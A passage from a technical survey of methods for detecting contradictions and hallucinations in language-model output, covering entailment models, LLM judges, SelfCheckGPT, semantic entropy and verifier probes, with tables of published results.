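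Their own remedy keeps a separate vector for each token. For two texts, it builds a grid in which the entry at row i and column j is the cosine between token i of the first and token j of the second. MaxSim takes only the highest value in each row, so it loses the pattern of the matches. A small neural network that reads the whole grid can learn that pattern, and it gave much lower scores to pairs with a negation, a role swap or a spatial change. The method still encodes each text separately, but the score depends on how their tokens match.

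One version of the biomedical search system in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) works in three steps. It finds candidate passages by matching words, filters them with NegEx, a set of rules for spotting negation in clinical text, and uses an entailment model to make the final decision. In a preliminary test, classifying single sentences instead of whole documents made contradiction detection 4.8 times better.

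## Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model reads both texts jointly, as a single input with a marker between them. Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. For each pair the model produces three raw scores, or logits: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For contradiction,

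P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c))

A system can flag a pair when contradiction is the most probable of the three labels, or when its probability exceeds a chosen cut-off.

### Splitting long answers

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, so detectors split answers into smaller pieces. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence of one answer with the whole of another. A sentence can still contain several claims, so the dataset *PropSegmEnt* (2022) divides sentences into propositions and labels each one against a whole document.

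Splitting answers into smaller pieces gives the model less text to search, but it can hide a contradiction. Suppose one answer says in two separate sentences that a train left at 9:40 and that the journey took 50 minutes, while another answer says the train arrived at 10:15. Neither of the two sentences alone conflicts with that arrival time, so a detector that compares single sentences would miss the contradiction. A detector that keeps the first answer whole would still have both figures. Splitting also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, so "He was born in 1960" no longer identifies anyone.

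According to *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the SelfCheckGPT method runs the entailment model once for each pair of sentence and sampled answer. Checking ten sentences against 20 samples therefore takes 200 runs, in addition to generating the 20 samples.

### A score without the neutral class

Manakul and his co-authors wanted to find false statements in a model's text without consulting any outside source. They reasoned that a model's samples should agree on facts it has learned and diverge on facts it has invented. For a sentence rᵢ and the n-th of N sampled passages, Sⁿ, their entailment score is

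P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The final score for the sentence is the average over the samples, of which they used 20:

S(rᵢ) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

The formula leaves out the neutral logit. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_c) gives 1 / (1 + exp(z_e − z_c)), so the score depends only on the difference between the contradiction and entailment logits, even when both are low. Suppose a sampled passage says the bridge is closed on Sundays, the sentence says it opened in 1932, and the model returns the logits in the first row below. The second row lowers only the neutral logit.

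| Pair | z_e | z_n | z_c | Three-way probability of contradiction | SelfCheckGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible difference | −2 | 4 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.73 |
| Likely contradiction | −2 | −4 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The two pairs get the same score, although the model assigns a very low probability to contradiction in the first and a high probability in the second. Averaging over 20 samples does not correct this if the other passages leave out the opening year too.

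The omission matters less for finding invented facts. If none of 20 passages mentions 1932, the year may well be made up, even though nothing contradicts it. But the formula does not measure missing support either, because when the neutral label dominates, the score depends on which of two nearly irrelevant logits is higher.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of ignoring the neutral class. They took questions with short answers, had a language model invent rival answers and write a passage supporting each, and paired the passages. A pair counted as a conflict if its passages supported different answers. They compared two rules, one that flags a pair if contradiction is the most probable label and one that flags it if contradiction is more probable than entailment. The second rule is the same as requiring a SelfCheckGPT score above 0.5.

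The table gives some of their results as percentages. Short passages are about a sentence long, and long ones about a paragraph. AlignScore and MiniCheck are factual-consistency models, which check whether one text contains all the information in another.

| Detector | Precision, short | Recall, short | Precision, long | Recall, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller entailment model, contradiction most probable | 96.6 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 42.5 |
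| Larger entailment model, contradiction most probable | 96.8 | 71.9 | 98.9 | 62.5 |
| Larger entailment model, neutral ignored | 86.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| AlignScore-large | 81.6 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 92.0 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 78.2 | 93.8 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet as judge | 97.2 | 73.4 | 98.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 91.8 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 89.4 | 20.4 | 95.7 | 24.3 |

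Ignoring the neutral class raised the larger entailment model's recall on short passages by 20 points and lowered its precision by 11. This trade-off looks favorable here partly because the non-contradictory pairs answer the same question in the same way, so few of them state different but compatible facts, such as a bridge's Sunday closing and its opening year. Precision would probably fall further on outputs with many such pairs.

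Most of these detectors found conflicts more easily when the passages shared wording, which makes a reversal hard to detect with embeddings. In a separate test, Cheng and her co-authors changed only the answer in a passage. Under the stricter rule, the larger entailment model caught 81.9% of these pairs, compared with 67.2% of independently written ones. GPT-4 caught 79.6%, compared with 68.5%, but AlignScore-large caught 63.1%, compared with 84.4%.

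### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with both texts and asked for a verdict. What it detects depends on the exact question. Manakul and his co-authors also tried a judge, asking it whether a sampled passage supported a sentence and scoring "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. A passage about Sunday closing does not support the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, so the correct reply is "no" and the pair gets the highest possible score, even though the two texts are compatible.

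Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) studied contradiction directly in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. A model first writes a description of a person or thing, and a small extraction program finds a fact in each sentence in the form subject, relation, object. In a description of one researcher, a sentence gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955. The model then receives the preceding text and the first two parts of the fact, "He; was born", and writes a sentence that supplies the third. This time it wrote that he was born in 1960. Because both sentences are about the same subject and relation, there is little doubt that they concern the same thing.

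A judge model reads the two sentences with the text that precedes them, explains whether they conflict, and then answers yes or no. If it finds a conflict, it deletes the conflicting detail in response to another prompt. The man was actually born in 1957, so neither sentence was correct. Both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of the contradictions the researchers found in ChatGPT's text.

On that text, GPT-4 as judge had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 82.1%. Two open-weight judges, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, were about as precise, at 95.3% and 90.0%, but found only 45.8% and 25.1% of the contradictions. Detection with ChatGPT used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description.

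Some later work spells out what a judge should count. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their responses, sets these conditions for a hard contradiction:

- Both claims concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They use the same conditions, time and measuring convention.
- They cannot both be true.
- The response neither withdraws one of them nor presents it as an alternative.

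A derivation that finds x = 3, checks it and then gives x = 5 as the final answer meets all four conditions. A chain of reasoning that first gives the train's arrival time as 10:15 and then corrects it to 10:30 fails the last one.

*LegalWiz* (2025) compared detectors on contradictions within single legal documents, some of them planted. An entailment model had 37.3% precision and 81.6% recall, so most of its alarms were false. A language-model judge was more balanced, with 74.4% precision and 76.3% recall. Combining the two verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) to 89.5%, from about 75% for the judge alone. The test pool contained only the planted contradictions and the pairs that the detectors had flagged, so the recall figures leave out any natural contradiction that every detector missed.

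Precision and recall can also overstate how well a judge detects contradictions if the positive class is agreement. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), a judge compared answers with the correct ones from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a precision of 98.89% and a recall of 100%. It recognised every matching answer, and about 1% of the answers it accepted did not match. Its recall for conflicting answers can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many conflicting answers there were.

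On a related task, *FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether judges detect when an AI system stores hearsay as established fact. On real output, nearly all of the notes a judge flagged were flagged correctly, but it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. Its explanations show that it passed a note if the rewriting had preserved the core claim. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Sonnet 5 reduced the number of missed notes but did not eliminate them. The experiment used only one prompt, so a better one might improve detection.

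Most of these judges missed far more contradictions than they falsely reported. A reported contradiction is therefore stronger evidence that two texts conflict than the lack of a report is that they agree.

### Long texts, order and missing steps

A contradiction is harder to detect when only one fact conflicts and the others agree. Cheng and her co-authors built passages from four facts each and varied how many of them conflicted. GPT-4 flagged 70.6% of the pairs with one conflicting fact and 98.0% of those with two. Under the stricter rule, the larger entailment model's detection rate rose from 54.4% to 87.0%, and the smaller one's from 21.1% to 48.0%.

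Long texts can cause false alarms too. Pielka and colleagues gave their German-language model two compatible texts, a customer's short praise for a shop's organic oils and a long account of a retailer who replaced a lost parcel and a broken bottle. The model labelled them a contradiction. It made the same mistake with two short sentences, one about demonstrators struggling with smoke and fog and the other about police using tear gas.

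The order of the two texts should not affect the verdict, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A. But Cheng and her co-authors found most detectors sensitive to the order and averaged the results over both orders. If a system checks each pair in only one order, some of its verdicts will depend on which text came first.

The train example poses a different difficulty, since neither text contains the arrival time of 10:30 that reveals the conflict. An entailment model has to calculate that time in a single pass and returns only three numbers, whereas a judge can write down the addition before giving a verdict. Mündler and his co-authors found that asking for an explanation first worked better than the other prompts they tried, so judges plausibly have an advantage here. But their example compares two birth years, and the conflicts in *ECON* that involve a question's answer are mostly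 between different names, dates or numbers. Neither test shows how reliably a judge handles a contradiction that appears only after a calculation.

Other conflicts depend on what a statement implies. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for privacy policies that promise not to sell personal information but elsewhere describe disclosing it to advertising partners. Both statements can be true if disclosure is not a sale, so they do not necessarily contradict each other under the definition used so far. However, in a 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general treated sharing data with advertising partners as a sale, and under that reading the two statements contradict each other.

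Brackin's pipeline narrowed the pairs with a similarity filter and an entailment model, then had three language models vote on the rest. Majority votes confirmed at least one conflict in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026. A re-run with different judges and no similarity cut-off confirmed pairs below the old cut-off at rates of the same order as pairs above it, so the filter had been discarding relevant pairs. No legal or privacy experts checked the verdicts, so the panel's precision is unknown.

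### Unclear reference and unfamiliar domains

An entailment model can learn from its training data to treat two sentences as descriptions of the same scene. In SNLI, all five annotators marked "A man is driving down a lonely road" as contradicting a sentence about a race car starting up in front of a crowd. That label is reasonable if both sentences are about the same car and the same road. But the same treatment leads a model to label a claim about coal in Wales as contradicting a sentence about rare-earth deposits elsewhere.

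*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence, of which only 66 were real contradictions. A T5 model trained on five entailment datasets found 61 of the 66. It also raised about 326 false alarms, so its precision was only 15.8%, even though its AUROC was 0.91, which means it usually ranked contradictions above other pairs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with eight worked examples in its prompt, reached a precision of 36.8% and a recall of 59.1%.

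These pairs are harder than a random sample because the researchers chose them from cases where another entailment model had already predicted entailment or contradiction, even though the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page. Precision on ordinary pairs should therefore be higher. *PropSegmEnt* gives a more realistic picture of how often unclear reference is a problem. Its annotators had to decide from context whether two texts described the same event. Contradictions were rare, which the paper attributes partly to how hard that was to decide.

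A change of subject matter also lowers accuracy. Brackin cites an entailment model that answered 66.34% of questions correctly in a statute-law contest, while such models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. The failed entailment repair in Frias's audit fits this pattern, but the test set was too small to show the cause.

### Checking reasoning chains

Both multiplication chains end in 180, so a detector can find a conflict between them only by comparing their steps. If the second chain contains 12 × 10 = 110, the detector must match that step with 12 × 10 = 120 in the first chain, even if the two steps appear in different places or use different wording.

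Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, applied the SelfCheckGPT scores to explanations. They put 742 difficult yes-or-no science questions to a range of models and compared each sentence of a model's main explanation with other explanations it gave for the same question. One version used an entailment model, and another used GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge. This can reveal differences between explanations that both answer "yes", but it has the same problems with the neutral class and with asking about support. Two sound explanations can rely on different facts, and either score may then treat the difference as a fault. A split of 180 into 110 and 70 might receive a high score whether or not it conflicts with the other chain.

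Other methods detect faults inside a single chain. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, used "self-contradictory" for correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer, and steps that contradict each other. Wrong reasoning that reaches the correct answer, as in the multiplication chain whose two mistakes cancel out, is an error but need not contain a contradiction.

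GPT-3.5 correctly answered 86% of 50 short questions about which person a pronoun refers to, yet 60% of its responses were self-contradictory in this broad sense. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to detect self-contradictory responses across their data. Even with a detailed list of reasoning faults, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) checks whether a chain of reasoning leads to the answer that follows it. The scanner gives a judge the question, reasoning and answer from a recorded transcript. If there is no answer, the judge marks the transcript "not applicable". Otherwise, it goes through six subtypes of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits, or labels the transcript consistent if none does. The fixed order is meant to keep the judge from defaulting to familiar labels such as reversal.

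Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts and created most of the inconsistencies in them by editing real transcripts. The table lists the subtypes in the order they are checked, with the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. The other 28 transcripts were consistent, borderline or not applicable.

| Subtype | What the judge looks for | Transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | Text that never engages with the question | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
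| Contradictory reasoning | Arguments in incompatible directions before the answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | Incoherent reasoning without a clear contradiction | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | A conclusion that differs from the answer | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | Specific considerations that the answer ignores | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | Reasoning too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

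Overall, Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.73 and 0.63, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.92 and 0.39. Santano revised the scanner repeatedly and chose Opus 4.6 for its results on this benchmark, so performance on new transcripts may be lower.

The zeros for contradictory reasoning come from only five examples, so the true recall could still be as high as about one half. The judge recognised all 15 consistent transcripts, and its precision of 0.94 for that label means that it called only about one faulty transcript consistent. It therefore seems to have noticed a problem in most of the contradictory transcripts but labelled it as something else. That may be enough for a system that only needs to flag problems, but the scanner's count of contradictions would be unreliable.

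Santano then scanned transcripts of three models on three sets of safety evaluations. The share of inconsistent transcripts ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the task, but most of these had absent or perfunctory reasoning, which is not a contradiction. In one clear reversal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked which stage of its development a fragment of a build file came from. Its reasoning ended by favouring an evaluation, but it answered pretraining. However, Gemini returns only a summary of its reasoning, so the transcript may be missing a step that would explain the change.

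The scanner would probably pass both multiplication chains. It reads each transcript separately and does not check correctness, and in each chain the reasoning and the answer both give 180. A program that recalculated every stated product would catch the error in 12 × 10 = 110, but it would not flag 110 + 70 = 180.

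## Disagreement across repeated samples, and mistakes that every sample repeats

A program can ask a language model the same question ten or twenty times and use an entailment model to compare the answers in pairs. Semantic entropy combines these verdicts into one number that measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it as a measure of a model's uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to find confabulations, defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The paper presents these as only a subset of the falsehoods that models write. A wrong answer that the model gives every time is not arbitrary in this sense.

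### From samples to a number

Because ordinary entropy also counts differences in wording, Kuhn and colleagues measure entropy over meanings, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

The second step groups two answers together if each entails the other, which it treats as having the same meaning. The program puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. The entailment model then classifies the pair in both orders, and both results must be entailment.

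Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program can skip many of them. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so the program needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Entailment models' judgments do not always follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

For the third step, let p(c | x) be the total probability of the answers in group c, given the question x. The semantic entropy is

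SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups c

In the paper's example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94 nats (using natural logarithms). Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Commercial services do not always reveal a model's probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a discrete version, due to Farquhar and his co-authors, that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the calculation is

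−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. McCabe et al. found that the discrete version usually tracks the original closely. Generating the samples takes most of the compute in either version, and some researchers avoid this step by training a probe to predict the entropy from a single hidden state.

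### Spread without contradiction

The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on how the groups are related. Suppose five of ten samples give 1932 as the date a bridge opened and five give 1923. The answers contradict each other, and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose the second five give "May 1932" instead. That answer entails "1932", but "1932" does not entail "May 1932", so the two form separate groups. The entropy is again 0.69 nats, although all ten answers can be true.

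The grouping rule treats the neutral and contradiction labels alike, since either one puts two answers in separate groups. A real contradiction can also produce lower entropy than a harmless extra detail. For example, if nine samples give 1932 and one gives 1923, the entropy is only 0.33.

The table applies the rule to the six small cases, as if a model had given the first text in five samples and the second in the other five.

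| Case | Does each text entail the other? | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes if both are about road traffic, otherwise only one way | 0 or 0.69 |
| One-word reversal | No | 0.69 |
| Contradiction by arithmetic | No | 0.69 |
| Compatible difference | No | 0.69 |
| Two chains | Yes for the final answers, no for the full chains | 0 or 0.69 |
| Repeated mistake | Yes | 0 |

Semantic entropy handles the train example more easily than a contradiction detector does. An entailment model that fails to do the addition may label the two sentences neutral, but that label still puts them in separate groups. The drawback is that an arrival time of 10:30, which fits the first sentence, would also form its own group.

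*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar examples from real questions. In one, two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated fail the entailment test because they present the information in a different order. The paper drops the groups and instead uses the average cosine similarity between the answers. This avoids splitting compatible answers, but it would score a mixture of "closed on Sundays" and "open on Sundays" as near agreement.

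The entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions, like "Name a continent on Earth". A model that named all seven continents equally often would have an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95 nats, without making a mistake. McCabe and colleagues therefore describe the scores in their study as indicators of semantic diversity rather than direct measures of factual inaccuracy.

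### How well the groups match human judgment

Kuhn and his co-authors checked the grouping step by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. The entailment model was 92.7% accurate at classifying whether answers meant the same thing on the TriviaQA dataset, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA.

McCabe and colleagues compared several ways of grouping answers. GPT-4o-mini answered each of their questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table covers the questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the person both grouped together or both separated. Normalized mutual information is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

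| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions, judged by a language model | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment in both directions, judged by an entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
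| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The embedding methods group answers that lie close together, counting two answers as neighbours if their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is at most a chosen radius. At the smallest radius, these methods matched the person's groups about as well as the entailment methods did, but at 0.15 the match was poor, so choosing the radius requires labelled examples.

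These results are consistent with the failure of embeddings on reversals, because the questions here ask for a name or a few words, and answers such as "Asia" and "Europe" differ in the only word that matters. In Frias's audit, two opposite instructions about a study drug were at a cosine distance of 0.04. If the encoder in this test also put them 0.04 apart, even the smallest radius would place them in one group.

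Splitting answers that mean the same thing into separate groups raises the entropy, and merging answers with different meanings lowers it. Taking too few samples usually lowers it too, because the samples miss rare meanings. McCabe et al. illustrate this with a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one.

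Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One of their corrections uses the number of samples n, the number of groups k and the number f₁ of groups with only one member:

estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁)

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10 / (10 − 1), or about 3.3. The formula divides by zero when every answer has its own group, so the researchers combined it with a second estimate that uses the entailment model's probabilities. In tests with five models of up to 12 billion parameters, both the combination and the second estimate alone flagged wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

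### Agreement as a sign of truth

Using semantic entropy to flag wrong answers assumes that a model's answers agree across samples when it is right and vary when it is wrong. SelfCheckGPT makes the same assumption, as does self-consistency, a method that samples several reasoning chains and keeps the most common final answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the premise of self-consistency is that several lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers.

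The assumption that a model's errors differ across samples holds often enough to be useful. In tests by Kuhn and his co-authors, semantic entropy predicted whether a model's answers were correct better than the comparable scores they tried. But a model can learn a false date as firmly as a true one and repeat it in every sample.

Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that reasoning before the answer makes a model's errors more alike. The study kept each model's weights fixed and switched only its reasoning mode on or off, across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong, so it was not just a result of the two modes failing on different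 problems.

The total loss was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also cut, by a factor of 2.7, the number of problems on which the variety of answers could affect a vote. After statistical correction, weighting votes by confidence did not beat plain majority voting in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. A higher probability assigned by a model to its answer could predict a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

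### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often the assumption fails. They had Llama 3.1 70B judge each model's temperature 0 answer against a reference answer. In a manual check of 300 of these verdicts, a person disagreed with one. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed one another, and inconsistent otherwise.

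Under this strict definition, an error counts as inconsistent even if 15 of the 16 answers agree, when the entropy is only 0.23 nats. Some inconsistent errors are therefore also hard to detect from samples. The count of self-consistent errors also depends on the number of samples, but it levelled off after about ten samples.

The table gives the counts on TriviaQA. The last column is the share of each model's errors that were self-consistent.

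| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
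| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but not fewer self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues describe the number of self-consistent errors as stable or slightly rising with size. On TriviaQA, though, the number more than tripled from the smallest Llama model to the largest and doubled across the Qwen models, with peaks at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 7 billion for Qwen. The smallest models may have few such errors because they rarely give any answer, right or wrong, 16 times in a row. The share of errors that are self-consistent rises more steadily with size, so semantic entropy misses a growing part of the errors that remain.

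Other studies found the same kind of error with different tests. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompt and distinguished errors that change with the prompt from those that persist. In its example, two versions of Llama 3 8B make the same mistake on a medical question, but only the instruction-tuned version repeats it consistently. The paper argues that the two kinds of error cause different harms, because varying errors hide the model's uncertainty while persistent ones spread misinformation.

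It is less clear why a model repeats a mistake. Tan and colleagues report that a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal always answered aluminum instead of magnesium, an error that also appears on blogs. The same model, asked which phase of the moon occurs when the earth is between the moon and the sun, answered a new moon instead of a full one. The first error may come from the training data and the second from confusing two related concepts, but the researchers had no access to the full training data and could not confirm either cause.

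### Detectors on matched sets of errors

Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two kinds of error. For each model and dataset, they built one subset whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent errors. Both subsets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so probes had equally many training examples in each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, with wrong answers as the positive cases.

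| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well but did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. Results were similar for the other models and on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.821 to 0.923 on inconsistent errors and 0.363 to 0.543 on self-consistent ones.

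This collapse follows almost entirely from how the errors are defined. If all samples of a wrong answer mean the same thing, its entropy is 0, so it can at best tie with right answers whose entropy is also 0. AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If a share q of the right answers has an entropy of 0, the AUROC is therefore q/2, which is at most 0.5. The few results slightly above 0.5 are possible because the detector used ten samples, not the full set used to define the errors. A better entailment model would not help, because the samples of each wrong answer do not differ in meaning.

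Real datasets contain both kinds of error. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the errors, if both are computed against the same right answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.923 on Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors and 0.522 on its self-consistent ones. With 21% of the model's errors self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be about 0.84. A detector can therefore have a respectable overall score while doing little better than chance on a whole class of errors.

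The probe results are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors does not force the probes' scores to fall. Each probe was a small neural network trained to separate right from wrong answers using the hidden state at the answer's last token. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.747 and 0.863 on self-consistent errors across the four models. The hidden state of a single answer therefore held some information about errors that 15 further samples did not reveal. However, the probes had the advantage of labelled examples, so this comparison alone does not show whether hidden states generally provide information beyond the text.

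The fall from 0.925 to 0.792 also suggests that the probe relies partly on signs of uncertainty, which are missing when the model repeats the same mistake. The probe trained on TriviaQA fell to 0.729, which suggests that some of what probes learn is specific to one set of questions.

### Making the answers vary

One response is to change the model so that its wrong answers vary more. Li et al. fine-tuned models on several differently worded correct answers to each question. In a second method, they trained models to prefer a varied set of correct answers to a repetitive one. The hope is that a model trained to vary its wording will also vary its meaning when it does not know the answer.

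Semantic entropy became better at detecting errors in most cases. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, combining both methods raised its AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning, without the added variety, raised it to 0.803. For Mistral 7B on SQuAD, the second method alone lowered it from 0.708 to 0.698. Fine-tuning changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the scores before and after cover different sets of errors. The average gains do not show how many of the repeated mistakes began to vary across samples.

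*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls repeated mistakes "stubborn hallucinations". It proposes to detect them through gradient sensitivity, which concerns how strongly a model responds to small changes, rather than by comparing samples.

### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues turn to a second model, which they call a verifier. The verifier doesn't answer the question. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's hidden states estimates whether that answer is wrong. If s_M is the score from the first model's probe and s_V the score from the verifier's, the combined score is

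score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

The weight λ ranges from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the verifier). The researchers chose it on separate validation data, though a fixed value of 0.5 also gave clear gains. The method needs one pass through the verifier and no extra sampling.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5 14B as verifier raised the probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866. Across all four models and both datasets, the gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.050 to 0.100 when they were trained and tested on different datasets. Most scores on inconsistent errors also rose slightly.

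The method relies on models seldom sharing the mistakes they repeat in every sample. To check this, the researchers took the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B and counted how often another model also made the same error in every sample.

| Other model | Same error on TriviaQA | Same error on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
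| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

The overlap was at most 28.7%, but the test may understate it. The test does not count a model that repeats the same mistake in 14 of its 15 samples, and it starts from the errors of only one model. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Ding found in an audit that confident errors recur across models from different providers, and concluded that agreement indicates correctness only under certain conditions.

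A large verifier may help mainly because it knows more answers, rather than because it makes different mistakes. With Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, small verifiers raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.871 with Qwen2.5 3B and to 0.883 with Llama 3.2 3B. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.938 and 0.951. The best λ was also higher for larger verifiers, so more of the score came from them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites a related result by Norman and co-authors, who found that judges without a reference answer agree with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves.

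The experiment doesn't show that the verifier's hidden states are needed either. A simpler system could ask the second model the same question and compare the two models' answers as text. Since at most 28.7% of the errors were shared, at least one of the second model's answers would have differed from the repeated mistake on at least 71% of these questions. Such a system would also raise a false alarm whenever the first model was right and the second wrong. Tan and colleagues mention such methods and object that they need 10 to 20 extra generations per question, but don't compare the methods' accuracy with that of the verifier's probe.

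### Errors that follow an earlier error

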